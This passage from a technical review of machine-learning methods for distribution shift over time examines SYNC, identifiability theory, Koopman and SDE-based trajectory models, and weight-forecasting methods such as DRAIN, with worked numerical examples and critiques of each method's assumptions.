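| Drifting cause, $Z_c^{dy}$ | $L$ | Image and label | Headlights, visible after dark |
| Drifting spurious factor, $Z_s^{dy}$ | $L$ | Image | Daylight |
| Mechanism factor, $Z^d$ | $L$ | Label | How strongly headlights indicate a vehicle |

Daylight predicts the label in this graph because it shares a background cause, $L$, with factors that determine the label. Given the two kinds of cause and the mechanism factor, the label is independent of both kinds of spurious factor. Conditioning on the causes alone would not be enough, because daylight would still provide information about the state of $L$, and so about the current relation between the causes and the label.

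### How SYNC looks for the causes

SYNC minimises a loss with three parts, and adjustable weights set the influence of the second and third. The first part is the negative of a sequential ELBO. The second is the mutual information between the static and drifting codes, summed over periods, as in MISTS. He and colleagues estimate it by mini-batch weighted sampling. For a code $z_i$ sampled from image $i$ in a batch of $B$ images, out of a dataset of $N$, they use

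$$\log q(z_i) \approx \log\Big[\frac{1}{BN}\sum_{j=1}^{B} q(z_i\mid x_j)\Big].$$

The estimator needs no extra network, but it is biased. If the codes carried no information, the true mutual information would be zero, but the estimate would be $\ln N$, or about 8.2 nats for 3,700 images. He and colleagues show that the estimate falls faster and more steadily in SYNC than in LSSAE. The fall is evidence of a trend towards independence, but because of the bias, the estimate's value can't be read directly as the amount of mutual information.

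The third part looks for the causes. A small network scores the dimensions of each code, and a mask keeps the highest-scoring 60%, about 19 of 32, as "causal". That percentage is a setting chosen in advance, so SYNC labels the same share of dimensions causal whatever the data contain. To train the mask for the static code, SYNC compares an image with one of the same class from the preceding period and with $M$ images of other classes, and maximises

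$$\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{s_i^-/\tau}}.$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity between the features of the two same-class images, $s_i^-$ is the similarity to the $i$-th image of another class, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The drifting code is compared with the static causal features of other images in the same period.

He and colleagues intend this score to approximate the mutual information between features in neighbouring periods, given the class. But for two unrelated images from fixed periods, this mutual information is zero whatever the features are, because once the class is known, neither image gives information about the other. The score is instead higher when features are similar within a class and different between classes.

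Daylight partly meets this description. With the 80% figures above, two images of the same class have the same light 68% of the time, and two images of different classes 32% of the time. The presence of a vehicle would match in 100% of same-class pairs and 0% of different-class pairs, so it should be the better feature if the encoder can detect it. If vehicles are small or hard to see, daylight may be better by this measure.

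At prediction time, SYNC computes the static and drifting codes from the test image and forecasts the mechanism factor. The drifting encoder starts from memory states saved in the last training period and, after each target period, replaces them with states computed from that period's images. Predictions several periods ahead therefore use unlabelled images from the periods in between, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

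The ablation on the rotated digits adds the losses one at a time:

| Training losses | Worst future domain | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-type loss only | 40.5% | 44.1% |
| Plus mutual information | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Plus mutual information and static causal loss | 44.1% | 48.7% |
| Plus mutual information and drifting causal loss | 42.9% | 49.2% |
| All | 45.8% | 50.8% |

The mutual-information loss adds 1.6 points to the average, and the two causal losses together add another 5.1. The static loss improves the worst domain more, while the drifting loss improves the average slightly more, which fits the idea that static features limit how far performance can fall. But the digits have no false cue comparable to daylight, since the angle does not favour any digit. The gain there probably comes from grouping images by class, and is little evidence that the losses remove false cues. For the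 camera, He and colleagues show attention maps in which SYNC focuses on the vehicle more than LSSAE does. A stronger test would change the light and leave the vehicle in place.

### What the optimal-predictor theorem assumes

He and colleagues call a predictor the optimal causal predictor for a period if it uses the causes and the mechanism factor, captures all the information they can give about the label, and would gain nothing from the spurious factors. In Theorem 2, they conclude that minimising SYNC's loss produces this predictor. This result requires a correct graph with no unobserved common causes, and the argument depends mostly on two further assumptions.

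One assumption is that causes resemble each other more than they resemble spurious factors. For the drifting factors, the paper presents the proposition that if drifting causes leave less uncertainty about the static causes than drifting spurious factors do, they share more information with the static causes. Shared information is the reduction in uncertainty, so both halves of the proposition state the same inequality. The proposition therefore gives no independent reason to expect the inequality to hold, and it is in doubt for daylight and vehicles.

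The other assumption, made in the proofs of the two lemmas behind the theorem, is that the learned features consist of a subset of the true causes and a subset of the true spurious factors. Each learned feature is then already a pure factor, and training only has to choose among them. But a real encoder could mix the shape of a vehicle with the brightness of the scene in one feature, and no mask could keep one and drop the other. The theorem therefore assumes much of the separation that SYNC is supposed to deliver.

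### When the true factors can be recovered

A model is identifiable if any two versions that give the data the same distribution also have the same latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as their order or scale. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that a broad class of models is not identifiable. With two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many transformations mix all of them together without changing their joint distribution. A decoder that undoes the mixing then produces the same data.

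For two independent standard Gaussian variables $s$ and $d$, an example is

$$u=\frac{s+d}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{d-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent standard Gaussians. No quantity of images can show whether the "real" factors are $s$ and $d$ or $u$ and $v$.

The theorem does not rule out success when the data have extra structure and the model uses it. Without such help, results were also poor in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and there was no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

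They found that stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less correlated but the means of the codes more correlated. The same gap could arise in SYNC, because its mutual-information estimator is written for sampled codes but its predictions use the means.

### How time and domain labels help

Drift is one kind of extra structure. Suppose that $s$ and $d$ are as above in one period, but the mean of $d$ rises to 2 in the next. The means of $u$ and $v$ then both rise to about 1.41. Requiring one latent variable to keep its distribution therefore rules out $u$ and $v$, but they are acceptable again if the model allows both variables to drift.

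Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a general result. They split a series into periods and train a network to tell which period each data point comes from. The data are an unknown invertible function of independent sources $s_i$, and a parameter $\lambda_i(t)$ sets, for example, the variance of source $i$ in period $t$. With equally long periods, the ideal network learns the log-ratios

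$$\log p_t(x)-\log p_1(x)=\sum_i\big[\lambda_i(t)-\lambda_i(1)\big]\,q(s_i)+c_t,$$

where $q$ is a fixed function such as a square and $c_t$ does not depend on $x$. The unknown function that mixes the sources distorts both densities equally, so its effect cancels. The network's features are therefore a linear mixture of the $q(s_i)$, which ordinary linear methods can separate.

The sources have to vary differently. Two sources can be distinguished if their variances over three periods are 1, 4, 1 and 1, 1, 4, but not if both are 1, 4, 9. Separating $n$ drifting sources this way takes at least $n+1$ periods. The result also covers cases where some sources stay the same, but then it recovers only the drifting ones individually.

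An identifiable variational autoencoder uses similar information in its prior, which depends on an observed context such as the domain. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) explains that this dependence determines the latent variables except for their order and the scale and shift of each one. The usual version requires the prior to belong to a particular family of distributions.

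The succession of states can help even if the overall distribution does not change. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, assume that each latent variable depends on the previous state and its own independent noise, and that the observation is an invertible function of the current state. The previous state must influence the distributions of the different variables in sufficiently varied ways. Noise that is Gaussian and has constant variance fails this condition. With a mean $m(z')$ that depends on the previous state $z'$, the log-density of the new state $z$ is

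$$-\frac{(z-m(z'))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Differentiating once with respect to $z'$ and once with respect to $z$ gives $m'(z')/\sigma^2$. Differentiating again with respect to $z$ gives zero. The theorem requires both derivatives to vary, so its condition fails here. The condition can hold if the variance also depends on the previous state.

For domain generalisation, it may be enough to separate the static factors as a group from the drifting ones. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) obtains a result of this kind when only part of the latent space varies between domains. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) likewise recovers groups of label-related factors, given enough source domains and changes with only a few degrees of freedom. Both papers concern domain adaptation, where the learner also has data from the target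 domain.

### Changing noise in continuous time

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, prove a result that needs only two regimes, however many latent variables there are. The hidden state follows a stochastic differential equation,

$$dz = f(z)\,dt + G_e\,dW, \qquad x=g(z).$$

Over a short time, the state moves according to a law $f$ and receives random shocks $dW$ whose size depends on the regime $e$. The law and the smooth, invertible observation function $g$ are the same in both regimes. The shocks to different latent variables are uncorrelated, with variances in the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_e=G_eG_e^\top$.

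Suppose that another set of latent variables fits the observations equally well, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that converts small changes in the old variables into changes in the new. Both regimes must satisfy $\tilde\Sigma_e=J\Sigma_eJ^\top$, where $\tilde\Sigma_e$ contains the new variances. Combining the two equations gives

$$J\,(\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}) = (\tilde\Sigma_2\tilde\Sigma_1^{-1})\,J.$$

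The matrices in brackets are diagonal and contain the ratio of each variable's noise variances in the two regimes. The entry $J_{ij}$ can be non-zero only if old variable $j$ and new variable $i$ have the same ratio. If all the ratios differ, each new variable corresponds to a single old one, up to order, scale and a constant shift. Changing the variances of two variables from (1, 1) to (2, 3) is therefore enough to separate them, while changing them to (2, 2) would still allow the variables to be mixed.

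In a simulation with five latent variables and a non-linear law, the average correlation between true and recovered variables was 0.998 with distinct ratios, 0.753 with equal ratios and 0.733 with only one regime. Wang and colleagues also used accelerometer data from the Hardanger Bridge in Norway, with low and high turbulence at similar wind speeds as the regimes. The true factors are unknown there, so they compared ten training runs. The average correlation between runs was 0.806, against 0.601 when they shuffled the turbulence labels, though runs that agree could still have recovered the wrong factors.

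The theorem also shows that $f$ can be recovered in the same coordinates, which matters for prediction because future states depend on $f$. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the identifiability of such transition functions much less than that of the states.

### Whether MISTS and SYNC qualify

MISTS and SYNC have some of the right ingredients. Both know which period each image belongs to, and their priors for the drifting factor depend on its history. They also have class labels, which the impossibility theorem does not allow for. But their papers do not show that either method meets a full set of identifiability conditions, and several conditions look doubtful:

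- **Number of periods.** SYNC's experiments use 10 to 19 training periods and mostly 32 latent dimensions. If all 32 drifted, the time-contrastive result would need 33 periods.
- **Continuous histories.** The results on transitions and on stochastic differential equations follow one system through time. In a drifting dataset such as the yearbooks, no single image has a history.
- **Invertibility.** The results for time series need an observation from which the latent state is recoverable. MISTS assumes this in its theory, but He and colleagues regard it as a strong assumption and do not adopt it.
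- **Use of the labels.** The Gaussian model behind MISTS lets the features depend on both label and period. The priors used in training ignore the label, so they do not exploit this.

The theorems in the two papers do not show that the labels "static", "drifting" and "causal" are correct. Xie and colleagues conclude from their bound that MISTS can identify the latent factors, but even a valid bound would concern only how well the model fits the data. SYNC's theorem assumes that the features are already separate. The two methods' mutual-information and class-comparison losses may still improve predictions, as the ablations suggest, but the labels need separate evidence. The rotated digits allow a simple check because the true angle of every image is known, and that angle should not be predictable from a truly static code.

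## Modelling how features move through time

LSSAE, MISTS and SYNC all train a decoder to reconstruct the input. Other methods drop the decoder, turn each input into a set of features, and model only how those features move from one domain to the next. These methods don't have to model every pixel, but nothing forces their features to keep information about the drift.

### The Koopman operator

Linear motion is easy to extrapolate, because moving $k$ steps ahead means multiplying by the same matrix $k$ times. Non-linear motion can sometimes become linear with the right extra features. Suppose a system with two coordinates follows the rule

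$$a' = 0.9a, \qquad b' = 0.5b + a^2.$$

No matrix acting on $(a,b)$ can produce the $a^2$ term. But if $c=a^2$ is added as a third feature, then $c'=0.81c$, and

$$\begin{pmatrix}a'\\b'\\c'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0&0\\0&0.5&1\\0&0&0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\c\end{pmatrix}.$$

The general idea goes back to work by Koopman in 1931. If the state moves by $x_{t+1}=F(x_t)$, the Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ turns any function $g$ of the state into the function that gives its next value:

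$$(\mathcal K g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

*Interpreting Temporal Graph Neural Networks with Koopman Theory* (2024) explains that this operator is linear even if $F$ is not, but acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. A finite matrix can represent it exactly only if the next value of every chosen feature is a linear combination of the current values of the same features. For $a'=a-a^2$, the next value of $a$ depends on $a^2$, whose next value depends on $a^3$ and $a^4$. Their next values depend on still higher powers, so the list of features never ends. According to *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), the operator describes the whole system only if the space of functions is rich enough. In practice, a network is trained to find a finite set of features that is close enough.

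### Temporal Koopman Networks

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators*, apply this idea to drifting domains. Their Temporal Koopman Networks (TKNets) have an encoder $\phi$, a set of measurement functions $g$ that compute further features, and a matrix $K$ that moves these features one domain ahead. The measurement functions can be fixed in advance, for example as sines and polynomials, or learned, and neither choice was better on every dataset. Koopman models can also describe how a classifier's weights change over time, as in *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026).

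In each training step, TKNets takes labelled examples from two neighbouring domains. It moves those from the earlier domain forward and averages them by class, which gives a forecast centre for each class $k$:

$$c^k_{i+1} = \frac{1}{|S^k_i|}\sum_{x\in S^k_i} K\,g(\phi(x)).$$

It then classifies examples from the later domain by their squared distance to these centres:

$$P(y=k\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\|g(\phi(x))-c^k_{i+1}\|^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(-\|g(\phi(x))-c^{j}_{i+1}\|^2\big)}.$$

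Training adjusts all three parts to make the correct labels more probable. The last source domain provides the forecast centres for the unseen target domain.

As an example, take two classes in the plane, centred on opposite sides of the origin and 2 units from it, that turn by 30° per domain. In the last source domain, the positive class is centred at 60°, or $(1,\,1.73)$. The matrix for a 30° turn moves this centre to

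$$\begin{pmatrix}0.87&-0.5\\0.5&0.87\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1.73\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The negative class moves to $(0,-2)$. A test point at $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ has a 93% probability of being positive under the old centres, but a 98% probability of being negative under the forecast centres.

The method assumes that one matrix fits every pair of neighbouring domains. Zeng and colleagues quantify this with a form of the $\lambda$-consistency described earlier. If the loss has range $B$ and there are $m$ source domains, their bound on the target risk is

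$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{forecast}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{2(m-1)}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=2}^{m}\mathrm{KL}_i} + B\sqrt{\lambda/2},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ measures the error in forecasting source domain $i$. With $B=1$, a $\lambda$ of 0.02 adds 0.1 to the bound, however many source domains there are. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ from the source data, because it also depends on how well the matrix fits the target domain.

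A low training loss does not guarantee an accurate forecast of the movement either. If a forecast centre misses an example by 3 units and the nearest wrong centre is 5 units away, the loss is close to zero. The loss could also be low if the encoder mapped each class to the same place in every source domain and $K$ were the identity matrix. A two-dimensional plot of TKNets' features shows the domains in order, so training did not end in this solution in that case.

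The experiments suggest that TKNets learns some of the movement. Zeng and colleagues rotated the digits in each 200-image domain by a fixed angle and tested on the next domain.

| Rotation per domain | ERM | TKNets |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| 10° | 79.4% | 88.3% |
| 20° | 53.1% | 84.1% |

TKNets' advantage over ERM also depends on the number of domains. With seven domains, including the target, ERM scored 81.3% and TKNets 81.1%, but with eleven, ERM scored 79.7% and TKNets 88.1%.

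The results are less encouraging on a synthetic test where the boundary turns by 12° per domain. TKNets scored only 95.0%, while a correct forecast of the rotation should score close to 100%. Training only on the last source domain scored 94.1%, even though it leaves the boundary 12° behind, which should mislabel about 7% of the points.

Zeng and colleagues also tried ordinary training with the domain's number as an extra input to the classifier. On two synthetic datasets, this raised average accuracy from 68.3% to at most 70.0%, compared with 94.6% for TKNets. However, the classifiers were linear. Adding the domain's number to a linear classifier can shift its boundary but not rotate it, and if each domain has its own weights, the target domain's weights are never trained.

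### Drift plus noise

TKNets moves in whole steps. The stochastic differential equations (SDEs) mentioned earlier work in continuous time, with a drift term and a noise term:

$$dz = f(z,t)\,dt + g(z,t)\,dW.$$

Here, $g$ is the size of the noise rather than a measurement function. Winther, Jeha and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations for Generative Machine Learning*, give the usual way to simulate such an equation, which is to take many short steps of length $\Delta t$:

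$$z_{t+\Delta t} \approx z_t + f(z_t,t)\,\Delta t + g(z_t,t)\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,1).$$

With $f=0.5$ and $g=0.2$, the state moves by 0.125 on average in a quarter of a period, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over a whole period it moves by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation grows with the square root of time, as in the earlier random walk, which is the case $f=0$ and $g^2=q$. Setting $g=0$ gives an ordinary differential equation with no randomness. Since $t$ can take any value, the domains need not be evenly spaced.

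### SDE-EDG step by step

In *Latent Trajectory Learning for Limited Timestamps under Distribution Shift over Time*, Zeng, Shui and colleagues (2024) use such equations in a method called SDE-EDG. They are concerned that drifting datasets have at most about 30 domains, while forecasting models usually learn from hundreds of time points. Training works as follows.

1. **Encoding.** An encoder turns each image into features, $z=\phi(x)$.
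2. **Matching.** For each example of class $k$ in domain $m$, the method finds the nearest example of the same class in a batch from domain $m+1$. It treats this match, $\tilde z$, as the later state of the same individual.
3. **Interpolating.** It draws a random fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the $\lambda$ above) and creates an intermediate point, $(1-\lambda)z+\lambda\tilde z$.
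4. **Fitting the movement.** Each class has its own drift $f_k$ and noise $g_k$, both neural networks. Training makes the matches and the intermediate points likely, given the starting points.
5. **Classifying.** The fitted equations generate features for each class at a given date, and Bayes' rule turns these into class probabilities.

For one feature and a single simulation step, the loss for a match in step 4 is

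$$-\log p(\tilde z\mid z) = \tfrac12\log(2\pi g_k^2\Delta t) + \frac{(\tilde z - z - f_k\Delta t)^2}{2g_k^2\Delta t}.$$

If three matches one period apart show movements of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the best-fitting constant drift is 0.5 and the best-fitting noise level is about 0.08.

The rule in step 5 is

$$P(y=k\mid z,t) = \frac{p(z\mid k,t)\,P(k\mid t)}{\sum_j p(z\mid j,t)\,P(j\mid t)}.$$

The density $p(z\mid k,t)$ is high if many of the generated features for class $k$ lie near $z$. Another network predicts the class proportions $P(k\mid t)$ from the date, and the model weights each density by its class's proportion. If the densities for two classes are 0.3 and 0.1, but the classes make up 20% and 80% of the domain, the first class has a probability of only 43%. A simpler version compares $z$ with the centre of each class's generated features and performs about equally well (52.4% against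 52.6% on the rotated digits).

The interpolation fills the gaps between dates but adds no new observations. It also conflicts slightly with the equation. Halfway through a period, an SDE with constant noise should have half its full-period variance, whereas points halfway along straight lines have only a quarter.

### What the noise stands for

SDE-EDG encodes each image as a single point and does not perform variational inference. Its noise describes how individuals differ in their movement, so collecting more images does not reduce it. Unlike SDE-EDG, LSSAE has a hidden state, which the model as written shares across the whole domain, and its approximate posterior represents uncertainty about that state.

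This matters for forecasts because the shocks to different individuals are independent and average out. With $g=1$ and 500 generated examples, random shocks move the centre of a class by only about 0.045 in one period. An unusually dark winter at the traffic camera would affect all the images and could move the centre by a full unit. The fitted noise may include past shocks of this kind, but the model still treats them as independent across images. SDE-EDG also does not model uncertainty in the drift $f_k$, although it learns the drift from only 10 to 27 source domains.

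### Trajectories of individuals never observed twice

The matching step creates artificial trajectories, since in the yearbooks it links portraits of different students. Biologists have a similar problem with single cells. *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* explains that measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so nobody can follow one cell through time. According to *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, trajectories inferred from such snapshots do not establish which cells descend from which.

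Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots*, note that many different processes produce the same sequence of distributions. For instance, the equation

$$dz = -az\,dt + \sqrt{2a}\,dW$$

keeps a standard Gaussian unchanged for any positive $a$, so snapshots of it cannot distinguish slow movement from fast. Whole paths would be more informative. Their jitter reveals the noise level, as *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) explains.

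*Gradient-flow SDEs have unique transient population dynamics* (2025) proves that snapshots determine both drift and noise under stricter assumptions: the drift always points downhill on a fixed landscape, the noise is constant and equal in all directions, and the distribution is not already at equilibrium. A steady rotation violates the first assumption, because nothing can travel downhill all the way round a circle. In the experiments of *Oh SnapMMD! Forecasting Stochastic Dynamics Beyond the Schrödinger Bridge's End* (2025), an unsuitable choice of noise level could lead to poor forecasts.

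A classifier, however, needs only the distribution of each class in the target period. Wrong matches are harmless if the fitted equation still gives the right distributions, but nearest-neighbour matching does not ensure this. Suppose the features of a class are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one domain and from 0.3 to 1.3 in the next. With very many examples, every feature above 0.3 has a match at almost the same position, so only those below 0.3 seem to move. The estimated average movement is therefore 0.045, while the true value is 0.3.

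Smaller batches reduce this bias but add noise. With a single candidate for each match, the average movement is correct, but the noise level estimated from the matches is about 0.41 even if every feature moved by exactly 0.3.

Matching works best when the drift changes different features from those that distinguish individuals. If one feature records handwriting and another the angle, the nearest digit in the next domain has similar handwriting, and the difference between the two shows the rotation. It would mislead in at least two other situations:

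- **A changing mix.** Suppose the share of long-haired students in a class rises from 20% to 60%. Long-haired students match with long-haired ones and short-haired with short-haired, so nobody seems to move. The model would forecast 20% again.
- **Large steps.** If a class has several clusters and moves by more than half the gap between them, examples may match with the wrong cluster, and the class can seem to move backwards.

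The encoder trains together with the rest of the model, so it may learn features that are easier to match. Zeng and colleagues do not directly test whether the matches are correct. They could do so with the rotated digits, since rotating an image by a further 10° gives its true counterpart in the next domain.

### Removing the path-alignment loss

The total loss is the classification loss plus $\alpha$ times the path-alignment loss from step 4. Zeng and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 200 on the rotated digits and on PowerSupply. Accuracy was lowest on both datasets without path alignment ($\alpha=0$), and highest with a weight of 1 for the digits and 10 for PowerSupply. Between 0.8 and 9, accuracy on the digits varied from 50.2% to 52.6% with no clear trend, so the exact weight matters little in that range. The experiment does not show whether the matching, the interpolation or the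 likelihood helps, because setting $\alpha$ to zero removes all three.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to feature collapse. Without path alignment, the encoder maps all examples of a class to nearly the same point, whichever source domain they come from. This is ideal for classifying the source data but leaves no movement to extrapolate.

The figure showing the collapse is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows paths generated for a synthetic dataset, apparently with the raw inputs as features. An encoder that leaves its inputs unchanged cannot collapse, so the figure probably shows the equation's paths not following the data.

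The path-alignment loss also permits collapse in principle. If all the features of a class coincide, every match has zero movement, a drift of zero fits perfectly, and the loss falls without limit as $g_k$ approaches zero. The classification loss keeps the classes apart, but neither loss keeps the domains apart. The benefit may therefore depend on how training proceeds, since the lowest possible loss would not provide it. A decoder would give more protection, because reconstructing a rotated digit requires features that encode its angle.

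### What a posterior over paths requires

SDE-EDG could in principle give each domain a shared state and infer it from all the domain's images. Training would then require a posterior over entire continuous paths of that state, which is infeasible to compute exactly, as *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) explains.

The posterior does have a convenient form. As Hu, Smith and Linderman (2025), in *SING*, set out, it is another SDE with the same noise as the prior but a different drift. The new drift solves a partial differential equation, which is generally expensive to compute unless the model is linear and Gaussian. Variational methods instead choose an approximate drift $f_q$ and maximise an ELBO. For a one-dimensional state with constant noise $g$, the penalty for departing from the prior drift $f_p$ is

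$$\frac12\int_0^T \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{(f_q-f_p)^2}{g^2}\right]dt,$$

plus a KL term for the starting state. A constant difference of 0.5 over four periods, with $g=1$, gives 0.5 nats.

The usual way to evaluate this integral is to step through a fine time grid at every training update. Hu and colleagues prove that the grid's error is at most proportional to the square root of the step length, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. Their method spreads the work over parallel processors, so the running time grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

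Newer methods avoid the grid by specifying the distribution of the state at each single time and sampling from it directly. *Closing the Approximation Gap in Simulation-free Latent SDEs* (Smith, Trippe and Linderman, 2026) shows that these single-time distributions can miss information about how states move. For example, if a round cloud of states rotates about its centre, its distribution never changes, so the distributions do not reveal the rotation. Earlier methods of this kind use one drift compatible with the distributions without searching for the one that best fits the model. The paper's method, Helmholtz-SDE, adds a correction that brings the drift closer to the prior's while leaving the single-time distributions unchanged.

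On a simulated chaotic system, Helmholtz-SDE took 124 seconds to reach a given loss, while SING took 3,696 seconds but had a slightly better final bound. Smith and colleagues also used daily counts of algae and the tiny animals that eat them, which rise and fall in a 6.7-day cycle. All the methods fitted the past counts plausibly, but in simulations from the learned equations, the cycle lasted 6.9 days with Helmholtz-SDE and 13.3 days with an earlier method, SDE Matching.

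These experiments had far more information about movement than a drifting dataset, which contains only one short history. The chaotic system had 1,024 separate histories, and the algae data had 255 observations. In a drifting dataset, hundreds of images per domain could determine the past states quite precisely, but many drift functions could still fit those states. A posterior over paths alone does not represent this uncertainty. An extension of SING represents it by placing a prior on the drift function and inferring the function together with the path.

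## Treating the model's weights as the drifting state

The classifier itself can also be the hidden state. Each period $t$ then has its own set of weights $\theta_t$, and a prior describes how one set leads to the next:

$$p(\theta_{1:T}\mid D_{1:T}) \;\propto\; p(\theta_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(\theta_t\mid\theta_{<t})\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i}p(y_{t,i}\mid x_{t,i},\theta_t).$$

The last product measures how well each period's weights predict that period's labels. The transition prior $p(\theta_t\mid\theta_{<t})$ makes some paths of weights more probable than others and extends the path to $\theta_{T+1}$. The formula does not include the distribution of the inputs, so a darker winter at the traffic camera matters only if a different classifier works better in the dark.

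The earlier example of a straight boundary that turns by 18° per period has two weights, the coordinates of the arrow. In the last two training periods the arrow points at 54° and 72°, so the weights are (0.588, 0.809) and (0.309, 0.951). Continuing each weight in a straight line gives (0.030, 1.093) for the next period. This arrow points at 88.4° instead of the true 90°, so the forecast classifier mislabels 0.9% of the points, while reusing the last period's classifier would mislabel 10%. Five periods ahead, however, the straight line gives 123° instead of 162° and mislabels 22%. The weights of a steadily turning boundary follow a circle, so a transition that rotates them would be right for any number of periods ahead.

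Kumagai and Iwata forecast linear classifiers in this way. A neural network has thousands or billions of weights, which raises the questions of how to forecast so many and whether they follow a regular path.

### Generating the weights with a recurrent network

Bai and colleagues call their method DRAIN. They treat the classifier as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as the values on the edges. The connections stay fixed while the values change. They also assume that the weights of period $s$ depend only on data up to that period, so the posterior factors as

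$$p(\theta_{1:T}\mid D_{1:T}) = \prod_{s=1}^{T} p(\theta_s\mid\theta_{1:s-1},D_{1:s}).$$

DRAIN is therefore a filter, and it works through the periods in order:

1. A draw of Gaussian noise sets the starting memory of an LSTM.
2. The LSTM outputs a short vector, and a decoder turns that vector into a full set of weights for the classifier.
3. The method adds a multiple of the weights from the last few periods to the new ones. This "skip connection" is meant to stop the LSTM from forgetting earlier periods.
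4. The classifier predicts the labels of the current period, and training adjusts the LSTM, the encoder and the decoder to reduce its errors.
5. The encoder compresses the resulting weights into an input for the LSTM's next step.

After the last training period, one more step produces the weights for the future period.

DRAIN is formulated as a Bayesian model but trained on ordinary prediction error, with no KL term and no prior on the weights. If the noise in step 1 makes the generated weights vary, the expected loss is an average over those weights, and it is lowest when every draw gives the single best set. The KL term in an ELBO would counteract this by penalising a distribution that is too narrow. Without it, any spread that remains in DRAIN's weights has not been fitted to the uncertainty in the data.

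Bai and colleagues prove that DRAIN's predictions have a smaller variance than those of a model fine-tuned on each period in turn, whose variance is no larger than that of a model trained on the pooled data. The proof assumes that all the distributions are Gaussian and that DRAIN updates its estimate of the drift by Bayes' rule. Each update then reduces the variance, while the two baselines never learn the drift and keep their initial uncertainty about it. The paper does not measure the variance in its experiments. A smaller variance is an advantage only if the forecast is accurate, and the fixed model's was not in the random-walk example.

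The error rates are measurements, each an average over ten runs on a single future period.

| Dataset | Pooled training | Last period only | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating 2-Moons | 22.4% | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| Rotated digits | 18.6% | 17.2% | 7.5% |
| Electricity demand | 23.0% | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Space shuttle sensors | 0.77% | 0.91% | 0.26% |
| Popularity of news articles | 33.8% | 36.0% | 38.3% |

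DRAIN also reduced the average error on house prices from 11.0 to 9.3 and on the energy use of household appliances from 10.2 to 6.4. It did worst on the news articles, which Bai and colleagues attribute to weak drift in those data. When drift is weak, as in the slow random walk, a flexible model of drift improves predictions little and can still fit noise as if it were a trend.

The skip connection accounts for much of the result. Without it, the error rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on 2-Moons and from 7.5% to 10.3% on the digits.

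### The cost of generating every weight

DRAIN's decoder needs a separate output for every weight of the classifier. If the decoder's last hidden layer has $d$ units and the classifier has $N$ weights, the decoder's output layer alone has about $Nd$ parameters, so the forecasting network can easily be much larger than the classifier.

Hosseini, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization*, avoid this by forecasting a small addition to the input. They train a transformer on the pooled data, then freeze it. For each period they learn a prompt, here a vector placed in front of the input. A second, single-layer transformer takes the prompts from past periods and outputs one for the next. Another prompt, shared by all periods, is meant to hold general knowledge.

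Hosseini and colleagues compared this method with DRAIN at predicting the returns of 14 cryptocurrencies over the next few minutes. Each month was a domain, with 36 months for training, one for validation and three for testing. DRAIN generated weights for the same transformer, and they also tried versions with deeper encoders and decoders than the original. Errors are given as root mean squares, in thousandths.

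| Method | Parameters | Training time | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pooled data | 69,000 | 239 s | 4.42 | 7.19 | 7.43 |
| DRAIN, two layers (original) | 8 million | 1,634 s | 4.27 | 7.03 | 7.24 |
| DRAIN, three layers | 239 million | 2,520 s | 3.90 | 6.75 | 6.89 |
| DRAIN, four layers | 254 million | 2,827 s | 3.61 | 6.69 | 6.70 |
| Prompts | 94,000 | 717 s | 3.53 | 6.61 | 6.74 |

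The three-layer DRAIN has about 2,500 times as many parameters as the prompting method, and its errors are 2–10% higher. The original design has only about 85 times as many, but its errors are 6–21% higher. The four-layer version's errors are close to those of the prompting method, and slightly lower in the third month.

Forecasting the drift contributed little here. With only the constant prompt, the errors were 3.57, 6.66 and 6.84, and adding the forecast prompt lowered them by 1–1.5%. Most of the improvement over the plain transformer came from the constant prompt. Forecasting helped more on electricity demand, where the error was 14.9% with only the constant prompt, 14.7% with only the forecast prompt and 10.6% with both.

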